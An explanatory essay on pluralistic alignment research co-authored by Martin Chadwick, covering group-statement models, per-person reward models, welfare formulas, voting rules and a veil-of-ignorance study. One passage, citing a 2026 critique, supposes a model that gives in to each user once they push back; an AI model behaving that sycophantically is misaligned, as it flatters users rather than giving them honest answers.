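# Martin Chadwick on pluralistic alignment and democratic input into AI

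## Chadwick's work and the case against training for an average user

Martin Chadwick is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of several studies on how AI systems might serve people who disagree with one another. The studies belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment tries to make these systems serve people whose values differ, whereas much alignment research has treated users as if they were one typical or average person.

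Chadwick and his co-authors have worked mostly on one version of this problem, in which a few people hold different opinions on a political question and a large language model (a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text) has to produce a short statement they can all accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write such statements in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, which also revises its statements after each person has privately criticised them, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) instead studied which principles people choose for an AI when they don't know how the choice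 will affect them.

### Career and authorship

Chadwick came to AI from the neuroscience of memory. He worked on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, as a graduate student of Eleanor Maguire at University College London (UCL) from 2009 to 2012, according to the entry *Martin J. Chadwick* on Neurotree, an online family tree of researchers. When he lectured on memory at the University of Oxford in November 2016, the university's *Dr Martin Chadwick* page listed his affiliations as UCL and DeepMind.

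In 2022 Chadwick co-authored two DeepMind papers on training language models from human judgements. In the GopherCite paper, Jacob Menick, Chadwick and colleagues taught a model to support its answers with verified quotes. In the Sparrow paper, Amelia Glaese, Chadwick and colleagues used human judgements to improve a dialogue system, including judgements on individual rules such as a ban on giving financial advice. The work on group statements came out the same year and used many of the same methods.

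Chadwick's Bluesky profile, mjchadwick.bsky.social (2025), lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The feed is mostly reposts and has nothing on alignment. There appears to be no public essay, talk or interview in which he sets out his own views on the subject, so the positions in these papers can be attributed to him only jointly with his co-authors.

How much of the work can be credited to Chadwick varies by paper. He, Michiel Bakker and Hannah Sheahan are equal first authors of the 2022 paper, which has eleven authors. He is fifth of twelve on the *Science* paper, whose contributions note lists him under conceptualization, methodology and project administration, but not writing, so the paper's wording is poor evidence of how he would put its claims himself. He is sixth of eight on the 2023 study, and that position doesn't show what he did.

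### How ratings train a language model

After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text but is not very good at following requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they train it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. One popular method uses human ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how much people will like a given text. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

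The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about banning cars from a city centre, one in favour (A) and one against (B), and 60 of them prefer A. The gap that best fits these choices is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula has no term for who did the rating, so the gap would be the same if, instead of being divided, all 100 people were equally hesitant and each picked A 60% of the time when asked repeatedly.

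The more the developers train the language model to score highly, the more often it gives answer A to everybody, including the 40 people who rejected it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe such methods as based on the assumption that the model should fit an "average" human preference, which treats the differences between people as noise.

They also looked for signs of this in real models. They gave several language models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, before and after fine-tuning, and measured how far the distribution of answers was from that of human respondents. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance to US respondents rose from 0.37 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after it. For Google's Gemma, the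 distance to Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance grew in almost every comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, but the team advised caution with its GPT-3 results because it could not confirm whether the "before" version OpenAI then offered was really the model without fine-tuning, or what OpenAI had done to the "after" version.

Fine-tuned models gave a narrower and less representative range of answers than they had before fine-tuning. That fits the complaint about averaging but doesn't prove it, because the experiment tested the fine-tuning process as a whole and did not compare pooled ratings with ratings kept separate. Other parts of the process may have caused some of the narrowing. Sorensen and colleagues call the result initial support for a hypothesis, which seems right. The models are also several generations old.

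### The argument of 2022

Bakker and colleagues grant that fine-tuning large models on ratings improved their performance on tests of alignment without reducing their general skill with language. They object to the method's assumption that preferences are the same from person to person and do not change.

Chadwick and his colleagues accept training for an average user for some tasks, such as summarising a newspaper article. A good summary has to get the article's facts right, so if two raters disagree, there's a fair chance that one of them has misread something, and with enough raters such mistakes cancel out. But two people can know all the same facts and still give opposite answers to a question the researchers put to participants in Britain, "Should we re-nationalise the railways?", because one cares more about public control and the other about the cost. Adding raters doesn't resolve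 that disagreement and only measures more precisely how many people are on each side.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because readers of a summary also differ in how long they want it and which facts they care about. Still, the article limits how far they can reasonably diverge, and nothing comparable limits reasonable disagreement about the railways.

If facts can't settle which political statement is a good one, the statement needs another source of legitimacy. For Bakker and colleagues, a group statement gets its legitimacy from the agreement of the particular people it is for. In earlier work, such as systems that cite evidence for their claims, legitimacy comes from outside sources that people generally accept as truthful and unbiased. The people who wrote the opinions must therefore also judge the group statement, a task that earlier research on summarising opinions (mostly product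 reviews) had left to third parties. The reward model must also predict each particular person's agreement, so it takes that person's written opinion as input along with the statement.

The disagreement they had in mind appeared in about half of the discussions, where at least one member of the group took the opposite side from the others. All the participants lived in the UK and came from one crowdsourcing platform, so a broader sample might well have been more divided.

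The paper's stated aim is to help groups of people align their values with one another. This differs from aligning an AI with people, which usually means making the system's own conduct suit the people it serves. A system could succeed completely at writing good group statements while a chatbot built on the same model still gave everyone the majority's answer. The system is therefore better seen as a tool for groups than as a general solution to the averaging problem.

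The paper also does much less about the other half of its complaint, that preferences are not static. In the 2022 set-up, each person writes an opinion once, and the system treats it as fixed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise pluralistic methods as a whole for taking in more people's values without modelling how those values change. They propose treating a person's preferences as shifting from one moment to the next, partly in response to what the AI does and how it presents the options. They draw on a large body of psychology, including the classic finding that people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. On this view, asking people for an opinion and then showing them an agreed text already affects what they want. The criticism has less force against the Habermas Machine, since Tessler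 and colleagues measured people's positions before and after deliberation, but measuring changes does not settle which ones are acceptable.

### Kinds of pluralism, and where a group statement fits

The field's most widely used taxonomy, from Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with one invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

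- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The model would set out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. (The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe views false balance.
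- Steerable pluralism means taking on a particular perspective faithfully when asked. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would answer consistently from that priority. Here the risk is stereotype, especially when the perspective is that of a broad social group.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If residents split 50/30/20 over the three options, so should the model's answers over many runs. This is useful for simulating a survey. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it needs a population to copy, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously have.

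A group statement is a single text and fits none of these categories. It need not display the range of views, and it does not reproduce their frequencies. Nor is it steering towards a group's perspective, because a group that disagrees has no single perspective to be faithful to. Sorensen and colleagues discuss the 2022 paper in a different part of their scheme, which covers tests for models. The relevant kind of test, which they call "jury-pluralistic", scores a text separately for each member of a chosen jury and then combines the scores with an explicit formula. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the range and prevalence of people's preferences. Both are worth doing, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

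Researchers have readily adopted the three kinds of pluralism, often as labels for quite different projects. *LIVS* (2025) collects local people's preferences about images of public spaces and relates its method to both Overton and distributional pluralism. About half of its comparisons came out neutral, as people often have no clear preference for a model to learn. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to offer several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their output. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations that each have their own decision-making policy. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the intended policy were about equally accurate in their final decisions, so checking only those decisions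 would have missed the difference.

Sources disagree about whether personalisation counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism, since the model steers towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani exclude it because predicting what one person likes does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. I think their distinction is more useful for reading Chadwick's work, because the 2022 system predicts individual agreement only as a step towards a text for the group.

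Wu and Bodhwani add that the original scheme is too loose about whose preferences count as the standard. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both the kind of pluralism and the people concerned clearly enough to go into their table. Some of these count more than once, so the table has 38 entries, of which 18 are for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton.

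Other critics raise more basic objections to the scheme. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that the scheme judges a set of responses, while each user sees only one conversation. A model could cover every view across its users and still give in to each of them as soon as they push back. A group statement avoids the simplest form of this problem because everyone in the group reads the same text, but that text can hide a disagreement just as well by smoothing it over. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three kinds neglect how values are organised and contested in society. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it recasts steering as designing a process for negotiating between different perspectives. Tessler and colleagues had already built a similar system and named it after Habermas, but the 2026 proposal is theoretical and leaves it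 to later research to test whether such systems work.

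## Predicting what each person will agree with

A system that writes a group statement for people who disagree needs a way to estimate whether each of them will accept it. Bakker and colleagues used one model to draft statements from the whole group's opinions and a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with each draft.

### From opinions to a group statement

Groups of four or five people in the UK met on a website and discussed a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Everyone rated the position statement ("We should lower the speed limit on roads") from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also had five minutes to write their opinion in 10 to 200 words, and the text box blocked pasting.

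The paper's example uses three opinions on speed limits. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, like 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because slower driving cuts pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third was mostly happy with current limits and liked the reduced ones around schools and parks.

The drafting model was a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its prompt presented the opinions as those of a citizens' jury that was about to announce its view. The model wrote 16 drafts while the participants waited, with the opinions in a different order each time. The reward model scored every draft against every opinion, which makes 48 scores for three people. The system then averaged the scores for each draft and showed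 the group the winner, which participants rated from 1 to 7. (Other ways of combining the scores made no reliable difference.)

According to the resulting statement, current speed limits are appropriate, but enforcement should be stricter, especially near schools, and there should be more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement includes something from each person's opinion, but it proposes no lower limits, although two of the three people wanted at least some limits reduced. One person had given fuel use and pollution as reasons for lower limits, and the statement uses them as reasons for more education instead.

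The drafting model needs all the opinions at once to find common ground between them. The reward model takes one opinion at a time because it predicts one person's rating, and in the main experiments people rated statements without seeing what the others had written. Taking one opinion at a time also lets the same reward model work for groups of different sizes. And since it gives a separate score for each person, the researchers could change how they combined the scores without retraining it.

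### Training the two models

The researchers wrote 152 questions by hand and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more. They removed those that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to provoke extremist views, which left 2,922. They set aside 302 on topics that training never covered. In all, 3,211 people in 746 groups took part, 1,524 in training and 1,687 in evaluation.

Participants rated each statement for quality as well as agreement. The drafting model learned only from statements with high quality ratings (the cut-off is 6 out of 7 in the paper's main text and 5 in its appendix). The researchers ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would still express a range of positions for the reward model to choose from.

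The reward model learned from the agreement ratings. If somebody gave one statement a 6 and another a 3, the two became a training pair. The researchers threw out pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, which left 10,434. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the score r(A) becomes r(q, o, A), because it depends on the question q and the person's opinion o as well as the statement A.

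The model can therefore score the same statement differently for two people with different opinions. When generating statements for training, the researchers silently left out up to two of the group's opinions, so the model learned from people's reactions to statements that ignored their opinions.

People are not perfectly consistent in their ratings, which limits how well any model can predict them. Participants rated every statement twice in the same session, and Bakker and colleagues excluded about a third of participants because their two sets of ratings didn't match well enough. On held-out questions, the reward model predicted which of two statements a participant preferred more accurately than six simple methods, such as always choosing the longer statement or the one that shared more words with the participant's opinion. A second round of data collection and training raised its accuracy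 by only about 1%.

### How the statements compared

The main evaluation compared the full system with three simpler versions. Two were Chinchilla without fine-tuning, one prompted with three worked examples and the other with none. The third was the fine-tuned drafting model writing a single draft, with no reward model to choose among several.

Based on average agreement, groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time. The full system also did better with the least satisfied member of each group, and the results held on unfamiliar topics.

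Only the comparison with the single-draft version isolates the reward model's effect, and there the advantage was smaller but still present. In a regression on the agreement ratings, fine-tuning added 0.40 over prompting with examples, and choosing with the reward model added another 0.12. On unfamiliar topics, these gains were 0.35 and 0.26. At least on familiar topics, then, training on well-rated writing raised agreement more than predicting what each person would think did.

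The appendix gives every rating for one discussion, on whether to ban smoking in the home. Person 3 wanted smoking banned everywhere, and the other three opposed a ban in the home.

| Version | What its statement proposed | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | No ban in the home, but a ban in public places | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Single draft | A ban in homes with children | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
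| Prompted with examples | A ban in the home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Prompted without examples | No ban in the home | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The full system's statement won by clearly supporting the majority view, and Person 3 still somewhat disagreed with it. The bottom row shows why prediction is hard. The statement there opposed a ban, yet the three people who opposed a ban somewhat disagreed with it, while the person who wanted one somewhat agreed. A model that predicted agreement only from which side each person was on would have got all four wrong.

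Each version of the system had two attempts per round to produce a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. On divisive questions, the full system succeeded in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 32% to 34% for the simpler versions. The margin is uncertain because the full system's 95% interval, 35.4% to 46.2%, overlaps with the others.

In a separate experiment, people rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the three other members of their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unfamiliar topics. The opinions were a weak baseline because people had written them to argue for their own views, and statements written to please all four group members should do better. A fairer comparison would be with statements people wrote for the group, which Tessler and colleagues tested later.

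### Tailoring and good writing

The system might have won by producing bland, sensible statements that almost anyone would accept. Bakker and colleagues tested this with statements based on only three or four of a group's five opinions. Participants didn't know whose opinions the system had left out. If blandness explained the result, the people left out should have liked the statements as much as the rest did.

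People whose opinions had been left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the quality of the writing only 0.10 points lower, which is not a reliable difference, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the content of the statements depended on the particular opinions supplied.

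Half a point is a modest effect, though. Much of the approval may have come from qualities that appeal to everyone, or the people left out may often have shared the views of someone included. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the drafting model, which took the opinions as input, from that of the reward model.

Tailoring a statement to a group also doesn't guarantee a compromise. One example in the appendix, which Bakker and colleagues chose at random from the divisive questions, asks whether the government should subsidise house prices. The system's statement is one new sentence followed by a single participant's opinion copied word for word, including a remark about "a handout to the idle". The statement is specific to the group, but it presents one member's opinion as a shared view by adding "we believe", even though another member had opposed subsidies altogether.

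It is also unclear why people preferred the full system's statements. These received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the simpler versions' statements, so people may have preferred them partly because they were better written. Or people may have given high quality ratings to statements they already agreed with. The paper also warns that confident or authoritative writers could have more influence over the result than others.

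The study drew on a narrow UK sample. Its groups were also small, partly because the model's prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. Newer models can take in far more text, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a hundred people.

### How well newer models predict individual views

General-purpose models can now attempt the reward model's task without special training. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, tested GPT-4o on data from Polis, an online platform where people post comments on a policy question and vote on each other's. The model read what a person had written and predicted how much they would agree with ten comments by others, five they had voted for and five they had voted against. For 84% of the 51 people tested, the average prediction was higher for the comments they had voted for, which is an easier test than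 predicting each vote correctly. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to overrate short, generic statements, so they added a separate score for detail. Without such a correction, a system that picks group statements by predicted agreement could end up choosing platitudes.

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, including Bakker, had an AI conduct 45-minute interviews with people in the US. GPT-4.1 then used the transcripts to predict their stances on three workplace policies, with an average accuracy of 82%. The interviewer had asked about the same topics, and in one case almost the same question, so the task was often more to recognise a stated view than to infer one.

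The 2022 reward model similarly had the person's opinion on the question at issue. Giving a model more of a person's opinion seems to improve its predictions. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a small Llama model estimated how well statements about abortion matched the opinions of 42 people. Its estimates tracked their ratings better when it received more of each opinion, but the correlation was still fairly low with the full text.

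Prediction is harder when the person hasn't addressed the question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed and surveyed 1,052 US adults. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to survey questions that it hasn't seen them answer. It was right 60.4% of the time from demographics alone, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview and the other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the model was fairly close to the best accuracy one could realistically expect. A smaller model reached 75.2% after fine-tuning on other people's answers to the same questions. This supports the basic 2022 design, which also combined a person's own words with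 training on other people's ratings.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Its accuracy, measured by how close its answers were to the real ones, was 0.748 out of 1, but it scored 0.746 from demographics alone and 0.734 with no information about the person. A model can score fairly well on this measure by giving everybody nearly the same answer. Correlation is more revealing because it measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher or lower than others on a given question, and it averaged only 0.20. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. The best frontier model stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject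 area and, similarly, models with no profile of the user still scored above chance.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a long-running Dutch survey. In the larger of two tasks, the best set-up matched people's exact answers about 54% of the time, against 48% for GPT-5.4 with no personal information. Accuracy was similar across age groups and between men and women, but it was lowest on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers. People with unusual patterns of answers are also the most likely to dissent from a group statement, so a system that relies on these predictions could overestimate how much they agree with it.

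Such errors are easy to miss if a model also does the checking. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind study by several of Chadwick's co-authors, tested models trained to write the criticisms that particular participants would make of a draft. Replacing the real criticisms with these imitations hardly changed participants' predicted agreement with the revised statement. But another agreement model made that prediction, and no participants rated the results. Jarrett and colleagues call for that human check, and intend the imitations for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

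## Combining preferences, and who chooses the rule

To pick one draft, the system has to combine the reward model's predictions for each person into a single score for each draft, and there is no neutral way to combine them. A draft that most of the group loves but one person finds appalling can rank first or last, depending on the formula.

Bakker and colleagues used a social welfare function, a formula that turns several people's scores into one score for the group. The paper credits Chadwick with the scheme for re-ranking drafts in this way, which makes it one of the few parts of the work with a clear link to him in particular. If u_i is person i's score and n is the number of people, the group's score is

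W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α, known as inequality aversion, sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

Suppose three people score two statements:

| Statement | Scores | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
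|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 1 | 5.00 | 3.66 | 1 |
| B | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4 |

A wins on the mean, and B wins on the other two. The winner changes at an α of about 0.56, and the scores alone provide no basis for choosing a value above or below that point.

### A choice that made no difference

The choice of formula had no visible effect in an experiment by Bakker and colleagues. The system chose drafts by the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum. Participants rated the winning drafts, and the researchers used those ratings to score each group on all three measures. If the formula mattered, drafts chosen by a given measure should have scored best on that measure, but no such pattern was visible.

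None of the formulas had the expected advantage. Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of formulas on three measures) differed reliably from chance, and it was the opposite of what was expected. Drafts chosen by the mean did better on the minimum rating than drafts chosen by the minimum. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

The paper's explanation is that choosing by the mean already raised the agreement of the least satisfied people, so all three formulas tended to give similar results. This fits the main evaluation, where statements chosen by the mean also did better with each group's least satisfied member. There are two other possible reasons. All 16 drafts came from one model reading the same opinions, so they may rarely have offered a choice as stark as the one between A and B. The minimum also depends on a single prediction, so one bad error can decide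 the outcome, whereas errors partly cancel out in a mean. The results are consistent with all three explanations. Developers can set α to any value, but there is no evidence yet that groups would notice the difference.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

The formula also needs scores that mean the same thing for everybody. Bakker and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences are cardinal (the size of a gap between scores is meaningful) and comparable between people. This is a strong assumption even when people provide the ratings themselves, because one person may save 7 for statements they would sign, while another gives it to anything they broadly like.

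The reward model has a more specific problem, because its training depended only on the gaps between each person's own scores. If the third person's scores in the example were all four points higher, every gap would stay the same, so the new scores would fit the training data equally well. A would now have 7, 7 and 5, and B would have 5, 4 and 8. A would still win on the mean by the same margin, but it would now also win on the minimum, by 5 to 4.

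The minimum depends on which member of a group is least satisfied, but the training comparisons contain no information about that. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one person's scores raises every statement's mean equally. This may be another reason why choosing by the minimum brought no benefit.

### Voting on the drafts

Tessler and colleagues stopped combining scores in 2024. Their Habermas Machine uses its predictions only to rank the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings like ballots. One person's 5 doesn't have to mean the same as another's, because a ranking records only the order in which a person prefers the drafts.

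The voting rule is the Schulze method. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system holds four simulated elections, each among 16 drafts, and the participants then rank the four winners in a real election under the same rule.

The Schulze method compares the options in pairs. If one option beats every other, it wins. The difficulty is that majorities can go round in a circle, as in an example with 23 voters from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (with the options relabelled here):

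| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. To break the circle, the Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are only as strong as their weakest step. Y beats X indirectly, through Z, with a strength of 13 (the smaller of 13 and 15). X's direct win over Y has a strength of only 12, so Y ranks above X. Y also ranks above Z, because its direct win has a strength of 13 and Z's indirect win over Y, through X, has a strength of 12. Y therefore wins.

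Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that would keep very similar drafts from splitting the vote, which is a danger when one model writes all the drafts. Suppose nine voters prefer draft A to draft B by 5 to 4, and the model then adds a near-copy of A. If people vote only for their first choice, A's five supporters might divide 3 to 2 between the two versions, and B would win with 4. Under the Schulze method, each version of A still beats B by 5 to 4, so one of them wins. But this guarantee holds only if every voter ranks the copies the same way relative to the other options. Chooi and colleagues call it brittle because drafts that are merely similar can still affect the result unpredictably.

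Rankings also throw away the strength of people's feelings. Two of the three people in the first example prefer the statement with scores of 7, 7 and 1, so it beats the one with 5, 4 and 4. There is no α to raise on behalf of the third person. Chooi and colleagues object that the method is inherently majoritarian and can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, which seems an odd property for a system that looks for common ground. (Whether the Habermas Machine neglected minorities in practice is a separate question, which the experiments with real groups address.)

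Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It lets any part of the group block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other statements. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all rank 70% of the statements above it. In a group of three with four drafts, one person could block a draft by ranking it last.

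Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules on simulated voters, with GPT-5 mini playing 100 invented people for each set of votes. They measured how far each winner was from being safe against every such block, with 0 as the ideal. On abortion, a rule designed to respect the veto core averaged 0.001, the Schulze method 0.011, a randomly chosen statement 0.061 and first-choice voting 0.087. The Schulze method's average was about ten times the best rule's, but it was much closer to the best rule than to first-choice voting. The test measured the property that the winning rule was designed to have, and doesn't show that real people would be happier with the results.

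The veto core also involves a hidden choice, because a minority's power to block depends on which drafts the model writes. If most drafts lean one way, people on the other side will find fewer they prefer. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

### The voting rule inside ordinary training

A developer who trains on pooled ratings has also chosen a voting rule, usually without meaning to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The equivalence is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

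The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers with strong but divided support. That may seem ideal for finding agreement, but critics say it rewards blandness. Adding a copy of an option can also change the winner. The same nine voters prefer A to B by 5 to 4, but suppose we add a copy of B that everybody ranks just below the original. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 10 points and B gets 13, so B wins. A reward model could similarly favour an answer because of how many paraphrases of it or its rivals were in the training data.

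A worse failure is possible when the reward model is too simple to fit everyone's choices. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge and colleagues, uses a common method from the study of voting, which is to write down basic requirements, or axioms, and check which rules meet them. One axiom is Pareto optimality, which requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can violate even this axiom.

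*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible models don't necessarily fix the problem, which can still arise with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks. Roughly, disagreement between voters limits how large the model's scores can get. The model then fits the most common comparisons, and those between very different answers, at the expense of others. The paper gives a remedy for linear models in an idealised setting where the training comparisons are spread evenly in every direction. Its proofs show that failures can happen but don't establish how often.

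The group-statement systems avoid this failure at the combining stage because they keep each person's predicted preferences separate. If everyone's predicted score is higher for one draft than for another, that draft also has the higher mean, geometric mean and minimum, and it ranks higher under the Schulze method. The predictions themselves can still be wrong.

### Choosing a rule before knowing who benefits

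The 23 ballots above can elect any of the three options, depending on the voting rule. Y wins under the Schulze method, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that Z wins under the Borda count, and X wins under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. Most methods violate the condition that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

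Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use this theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Developers can use it to work out what they give up with each rule, but somebody still has to decide which loss is acceptable, as the research team did in 2022 and 2024.

The 2023 study that Chadwick co-authored tested a way for the people affected to choose the rule. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it, so that they couldn't favour themselves. He expected them to give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever produced the most benefit overall. In the 2023 study, Weidinger and colleagues turned this disagreement into an experiment about an AI assistant.

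Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some with many more trees than others. The other three members were bots, which most participants believed to be people. A bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. The participant chose one of two principles for the AI: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. About half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest did not.

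The table gives the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. A value of 2 means the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Set-up | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Basic task, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
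| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect (P = 0.21) |

The small studies give very uncertain estimates, so the two large ones are more reliable. They suggest that the veil somewhat more than doubled the odds.

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, 66% of the people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil stuck with that choice when it now went against their own interests, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. People who had chosen the other principle were no more likely to stick with it if they had chosen behind the veil (29% against 33%). Participants' explanations also mentioned fairness more often behind the veil. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the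 veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifications rather than causes.

Study 5 matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. Participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but without the verbal descriptions the effect was no longer reliable. If the effect depends on a phrase like "most disadvantaged", then whoever words the options has a lot of influence over the result. Participants also had only two options. Neither was a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, although earlier experiments had found support for such principles. All the participants lived in the UK, and the stakes were small.

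The two principles closely resemble the two ends of the welfare function, with the total at α = 0 and the worst-off as α grows without limit. Rawls's argument gives priority to the disadvantaged, and it would take a further argument to extend that priority to dissenters and justify a high α in a system for writing group statements. The worst-off person in the harvest had a poor field through no fault of their own, while the person least satisfied with a group statement may simply hold an unusual opinion, and may be rich and influential. Behind the veil, most people chose to help the disadvantaged but many did not, so a group would also need a rule for choosing between the principles.

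### Asking the public for principles

Developers have also asked the public directly what principles an AI should follow. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's researchers said they chose their original list "in a fairly ad-hoc way". In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI compared the judgements of about 1,000 people with its written rules for how its models should behave.

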